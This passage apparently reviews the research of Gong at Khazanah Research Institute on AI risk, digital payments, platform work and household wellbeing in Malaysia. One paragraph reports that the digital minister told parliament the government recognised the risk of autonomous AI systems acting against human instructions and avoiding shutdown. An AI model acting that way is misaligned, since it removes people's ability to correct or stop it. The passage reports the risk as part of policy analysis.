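A month later, Gong and Khoo (2025) explained the report to general readers in *What AI Risks Concern Malaysia?*, using everyday examples of the three kinds of risk. To illustrate being left behind, they described established firms that lose business to newer, more digitally competent rivals. Their examples of malicious use were cyberattacks, scams, lethal drones and deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, video or audio), and they said deepfakes are especially dangerous during election campaigns.

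The research includes four examples of unintended harm from AI. Image generators tend to draw doctors as men and nurses as women, because their training data follows the same pattern. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone in the United States. Firms that automate routine tasks may lay off workers or stop hiring, which could raise unemployment or lower wages. American lawyers have submitted briefs written with ChatGPT that cited cases it had made up. The lawyers' case depended as much on the users as on the system, since looking up the citations would have revealed the problem, and this supports the emphasis on readiness.

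Gong and Khoo also pointed out that some harm is legal. Social media companies gather large amounts of personal data to make their predictions more accurate, and competition pushes them to gather more. Privacy laws do little to limit this if users don't know their rights and a few platforms set the terms.

Gong and Khoo recommended improving readiness through clear guidelines, better skills, public education and more resources. They ended by urging Malaysia to do this now, "without speculating about uncertain risks such as AI superintelligence". Many AI researchers worry that people could lose control of a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task. Gong and Khoo called this risk uncertain but did not argue the point further.

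There is a reasonable case for their priority. The report had found that Malaysia has few officials who understand AI, and time they spend on superintelligence would leave less for fraud and biased software, which already have victims. A ministry can count scams and find out whether its measures reduce them, but it has no comparable way to test a policy on superintelligence. Malaysia also has little say in how American and Chinese laboratories build their most powerful models. Much of the preparation is the same anyway, since trained regulators and records of AI accidents would also help a country cope with more dangerous systems.

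But uncertainty is a poor reason to ignore a risk that could do very large and permanent damage. Institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty may well start too late. Gong and Khoo's own list also includes uncertain forecasts. Nobody knows how much Malaysia would lose by adopting AI slowly, or whether automation will cause mass unemployment, and they sensibly wanted to prepare for both. In 2023, Gong and Tan had treated Malaysia's lack of influence over foreign laboratories as a reason to press for international rules.

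On 28 February 2025, two days after the article appeared, KRI held a meeting of policymakers, researchers and AI experts on recent developments in global AI safety and Malaysia's part in global governance (Khazanah Research Institute, *Roundtable Discussion*, 2025). In *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*, Yeoh and Tan wrote that governments were turning from safety towards faster development in 2025, and argued that Southeast Asian countries needed to cooperate on AI risks that cross borders. Bryan Yeoh worked at the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a technology policy body.

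The sentence on superintelligence reflects Gong's view in February 2025, which may have changed since. AI has advanced a great deal in that time, and the Malaysian government now treats part of the problem as current. On 28 October 2026, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the government recognised the risk of autonomous AI systems acting against human instructions and avoiding shutdown, and cited reports by the American AI company Anthropic. He said the planned AI Governance Bill would respond to this risk, according to Awani's Malay-language news report *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*.

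An AI system can disobey an instruction without being superintelligent, so a government can take loss of control seriously without forecasting how far AI will advance. Gong and Khoo did not discuss this possibility in their article. However, Gobind said the Bill would also deal with impersonation and false information, which are close to the malicious uses that Gong and Khoo had wanted Malaysia to tackle first.

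The Bill would apply to both developers and deployers of AI, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). It would hold people or organisations responsible for harm caused by AI, as Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026) reported, and high-risk systems would face stricter controls, testing and human oversight. In The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026), Gobind described the Bill as a preventive layer on top of existing laws. In October he expected to introduce it in parliament early in 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

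This goes further than the standards most people at KRI's roundtable had preferred, though KRI had allowed for tighter laws later. The Bill's proposed system for reporting AI incidents closely resembles KRI's advice. It would help the government spot patterns and adjust its safeguards, and would be linked to existing expertise in each sector, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Tan and Nik Sharifulden had named incident reporting as a regulatory tool and warned that oversight would probably depend on some form of mandatory reporting. Companies rarely report their own failures voluntarily, so the system's effectiveness will depend largely on whether the final text requires them to.

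The government is also developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute to research and test AI risks and set safety standards, Xinhua reported in November 2026. The institute will belong to AI Malaysia, which Gobind wants to provide specialist AI expertise. KRI had asked for a single agency to end the overlap between government bodies, but Gobind did not explain how AI Malaysia relates to the National AI Office.

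## Payments, platform work and household wellbeing, April 2025 to late 2026

In April 2025, Gong published four short articles on financial technology on consecutive days. The series, "Bridging Borders", covers the growth of digital payments in Malaysia, the rules that govern them and the links that carry payments abroad. It also continues her work on internet access, since people need a phone and a signal to use a banking app.

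### Digital payments

In *Bridging Borders I* (2025), Gong used central bank figures to trace the growth of digital payments. From 2011 to 2019, the number of bank accounts stayed fairly constant, while online accounts rose steadily and online transactions rose steeply. Existing customers seem to have moved online, but Gong cautioned that it was impossible to tell from public data whether digital payments had reached new people. From 2019 to 2024, the number of payments with e-money, which users load into an app in advance, grew more than the number of card payments. The total value of e-money payments remained below that of credit card payments, so people probably use e-money mostly for small purchases. There were no figures for mobile payments outside banking apps, the kind most likely to reach people without a bank account.

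In *Bridging Borders II* (2025), Gong attributes much of the growth to the Interoperable Credit Transfer Framework, a 2019 central bank rule that let customers send money between banks and e-money companies over shared infrastructure. Before that, a shop needed a separate arrangement with each e-money app and often displayed five or more QR codes. The central bank also required PayNet, which runs the shared network, to create a common code, DuitNow QR, which small businesses pay no fee to use.

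In 2020 Gong worried that a few private platforms could gain a foothold that would be hard to undo. A common code reduces that risk, because a shop no longer has to choose between apps. The framework made it easier to switch, but Gong thinks it may also have helped reduce the number of competitors in the e-money market, where most people now seem to use their bank's app or one of a few large apps such as Grab.

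The central bank was more cautious with digital banks, which have no branches. It considered 29 applications and awarded five licences in 2022. It also required each bank to pass readiness testing, which it would audit itself, before opening to the public. Three had opened by early 2025. Readiness testing can show that a bank's systems work, but not whom the bank serves. At the end of 2024 the three banks held RM2.3 billion (ringgit, the Malaysian currency) for 1.3 million customers, or about RM1,770 per customer, and 60% of the customers were in underserved areas.

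Customers in underserved areas may already have had accounts elsewhere, so Gong asked for figures on how many had previously had no bank. She also thought the official estimate that 96% of adults have an active deposit account was too high, because many people have several. Her objection holds only if the central bank counted accounts instead of people, and she does not show that it did.

*Bridging Borders III* (2025) describes demand for cross-border payments from tourists, traders and migrant workers sending money home. Malaysia and Singapore linked their instant payment systems in 2023. Linking countries in pairs becomes laborious, since five countries would need ten links. Project Nexus, an initiative of the Bank for International Settlements, would instead have each country connect once to a shared platform. Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and India were preparing to use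 it. Besides software, the countries need to agree on governance, oversight and a commercial model, which the project's blueprint covers.

Easier payments also help criminals. In *Bridging Borders IV* (2025), Gong reported that online scams had cost more than 95,800 Malaysians at least RM3 billion between 2021 and April 2024, or roughly RM31,000 per victim. Women aged 21 to 30 were the most common victims of online crime in 2023, although many people assume that the elderly are most at risk. Gong also warned that easy credit could push people with little financial knowledge into debt, that nobody is legally liable for fraud in decentralised finance, which bypasses banks, and that Malaysia could come to rely too heavily on foreign technology companies.

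### Digital public infrastructure

The payments articles belong to a larger project. According to Khazanah Research Institute, Gong is researching digital public infrastructure, the shared digital systems on which governments and companies build services. She is studying three parts of it: digital identity, digital payments and data exchange. A cash benefit could use all three. The applicant would prove their identity online, the welfare office would get their income record from the tax office, and the money would go straight to their account.

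Gong uses India as her example of such a system. India Stack combines identity checks, payments and data exchange, and its payment system works with apps such as Google Pay and WhatsApp. Those apps are not allowed to collect data on individual transactions, and users decide whether to share their own data. This is close to what Gong and Tan asked for in 2023, that companies collect only the data they need.

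However, Gong points out that digital banks can use transaction records to judge whether someone without a credit history can repay a loan. Strict privacy rules make this harder. Letting users choose whether to share their data is a reasonable compromise, but a poor borrower who has to hand over the records to get a loan has little choice. To guide policy, the research will have to specify which uses of the data a lender may ask for.

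Gong has recently published more on payments than on identity or data exchange. KRI also credits her with work on digital health records, which are an obvious candidate for data exchange. Her colleague Salbiah Idris wrote about identity in February 2026, including users who cannot log in or recover their access, according to Khazanah Research Institute's *Digital Infrastructure & Access*. Such failures are more serious in shared systems, because one lost login can shut a person out of several services.

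### AI and platform work

Gong had studied platform work for longer than payments. *#NetworkedNation* had a chapter on it, and in April 2024 *The Plight of Platform Workers Under Algorithmic Management in Southeast Asia* (Tan and Gong, 2024) used the region's drivers as a case study. Algorithmic management means using software to do a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting schedules and monitoring performance. In June 2026 Gong returned to the subject with Shazrul Ariff Suhaimi in *AI and the Future of Work* (Gong and Suhaimi, 2026).

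Gong and Suhaimi study the "sharing economy", in which people share assets such as cars and rooms, or their own time and skills. It is broader than platform work because it does not require a platform, so it can include a consultant on a retainer. Malaysia had 246 home-grown platforms in early 2025, with a market of about RM18.8 billion. Graduates increasingly work in this economy. The share of tertiary-educated workers in non-standard employment rose from 8.6% in 2013 to 15.8% in 2021, which Gong and Suhaimi attribute partly to a shortage of highly skilled jobs.

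*Shifting Tides*, KRI's 2024 report on the careers of skilled workers, includes pay figures for freelancers, the category in which Gong and Suhaimi place sharing economy workers. Among freelancers, 51.5% earned less than RM1,500 a month, the minimum wage in 2024, and only 1.8% earned more than RM5,000. In the same group, 41.1% had no social protection. They paid into neither the national retirement fund nor the social security scheme, so an accident could leave them with no income.

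These numbers describe self-employed graduates, and the freelancers among them presumably include designers and tutors as well as drivers. Hourly pay also can't be worked out from monthly income without knowing the hours worked. KRI left out these distinctions when it promoted a radio discussion of the article in July. KRI's *Gig Workers vs The Algorithm* (2026) opens by stating that more than half of Malaysia's gig workers earn below RM1,500, which the article does not establish. Drivers without degrees might earn less than the graduates or, if they work longer hours, more.

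Gong and Suhaimi cite three effects of algorithmic management from Gong's 2024 research with Tan. The first is that work becomes more individual. When software assigns shifts, workers no longer have to negotiate them with a manager or each other, and they share few breaks or meetings. Many people like this flexibility, but workers who never meet will find it hard to discover that they share a complaint, let alone act on it together.

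Algorithmic management also makes roles and obligations less clear. Labour law is written for an employer, an employee and a supervisor, but it is often unclear whether a driver is an employee or who is liable when a shared car crashes. Informal obligations can also disappear. Gong and Suhaimi give the example of a manager who knows that an employee has to leave early on Wednesdays to take a sick parent to the doctor. Software built to maximise output may never receive that information, although a developer could add a box for it. Some human managers would refuse the request, but the employee could at least argue with them.

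The third effect is a concentration of power. The software constantly collects data on how people work, which platforms can see but workers rarely can. A driver whose income suddenly falls can't tell whether demand is down, a customer complained or the company changed the formula. Even a fairly simple scheduling program could do the same harm if nobody had to explain its decisions.

The article supports these claims with reasoning and illustrations, without new surveys or interviews. It makes a good case that the harms can happen, but does not measure how common they are or compare them with the benefits, such as shorter waits between passengers. Platforms hold most of the data needed for this, so researchers would probably need a law or an agreement to get it.

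Gong and Suhaimi recommend better training, support for workers' associations and clear procedures for complaints and appeals. They criticise Bina Kerjaya 2.0, a 2024 scheme that paid up to RM4,000 to help self-employed and gig workers move into standard jobs, because it covered a single course and was open only to diploma holders. They want it to include people with degrees. This is probably their weakest proposal. If graduates drive for a living because there are too few skilled jobs, another certificate will help some of them compete for those jobs but won't create more.

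The other two proposals overlap with a new law. Gong and Suhaimi describe the Gig Workers Bill, which parliament passed in 2025, as a minimum standard of protection. They note that some critics thought it did too much and others too little, but they do not examine its provisions. Cheng's *The future of gig work in Malaysia* explains that the resulting Act covers people paid for services under a service agreement, whether they work for a platform or, in certain industries, for another contracting party. This gives them a legal status even if they are not employees. The Act also standardises service agreements, sets out basic rights and is meant to increase transparency.

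The law also establishes formal ways to resolve disputes, so part of what Gong and Suhaimi recommend is already enacted. Their proposal goes further by asking that the rules define the limits of software and the responsibilities of the people behind it. This matters for appeals because a tribunal can easily decide whether a platform paid the agreed fare, but it can't fairly judge why an app stopped offering someone work unless the platform has to disclose how the app allocates work.

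Collective bargaining is the larger gap. The Act affirms gig workers' freedom of association, but ISIS Malaysia (2026), a policy institute, suggests future talks should explore how associations could start collective bargaining and reach enforceable agreements. It also thinks the Act's success depends on whether the Gig Workers' Consultative Council can build consensus and coordinate government agencies. Gong and Suhaimi want associations to have a say in business and policy decisions, including talks on wage agreements. This recommendation may be the most important of the three, because drivers who can form associations but cannot make a platform negotiate have little power over the algorithm that sets their pay.

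The article also shifts the emphasis of Gong's account of AI risk. In February 2025 she and Khoo discussed work mainly in terms of automation and proposed better readiness as the remedy. The June 2026 article concerns workers who still have jobs but are managed by software, and Gong and Suhaimi ask for representation and a right of appeal as well as skills. This is hardly a change of mind, since the analysis dates from 2024 and fits the description of structural harm in KRI's AI report. The article does not return to superintelligence, so it does not show whether Gong still thinks Malaysia should leave that risk aside.

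### Household wellbeing and a wider range of subjects

In its 2026 listings, KRI credits Gong with work well outside digital policy, including a May article on how Malaysia can withstand oil price spikes, which it files under gig work as well as public finance and energy, and September reflections on the country's development. Her post is still in digital policy. KRI called her Deputy Director of Research in 2025 and Associate Director of Research by May 2026. Her colleague Christopher Choong's title also changed from deputy director to associate director between KRI's profile *Christopher Choong Weng Wai* and the later *Dr Christopher Choong Weng Wai*, which suggests that KRI changed its titles generally.

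The largest of these works is *The State of Households 2026*, which KRI published on 23 October. It is part of KRI's flagship series on household income, spending and welfare, which relies particularly on the official Household Income and Expenditure Survey, according to KRI's *The State of Households*. The 2026 edition examines how economic conditions and regional inequalities affect people's quality of life, according to KRI's *Income & Consumption*.

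Those listings name only Gong. But KRI also lists the June article under her name alone, although Suhaimi co-wrote it, so a listing is poor evidence of who did the research. Her part in the household report is unclear, so its findings are best credited to KRI.

Household wellbeing has improved overall, but the poorest households have almost no money to spare. Ahmad Tarmizi (2026), in *Kesejahteraan isi rumah meningkat, jurang pendapatan masih ketara*, links the improvement to higher incomes, more people in work and nearly universal access to basic amenities. In 2024, the poorest tenth of households had 1.9% of their gross income left after essential spending, down from 10.8% in 2019, according to a Tamil-language news report by Malaysiakini (2026). Their median gross income was RM2,227 a month, so a typical household in this group had about RM42 left before taxes and loan payments.

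These households are also the most exposed to food prices. Food took 38.3% of their spending, compared with 24.5% for the richest tenth. Malaysia imports much of its food from a few countries that are vulnerable to climate change. Wellbeing varied between states and districts, partly because of differences in infrastructure and economic opportunity. Malaysiakini reported that KRI recommended continuing cash aid and subsidies while investing in infrastructure and public services with longer-term benefits.

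Some families will have moved into or out of the poorest tenth since 2019, so the comparison does not follow the same families. RM42 a month helps to explain why Gong's early research on internet access found fewer broadband subscriptions among poorer households, even though data was affordable. A family that saved the full RM42 each month would need about four years to buy a RM2,000 laptop.
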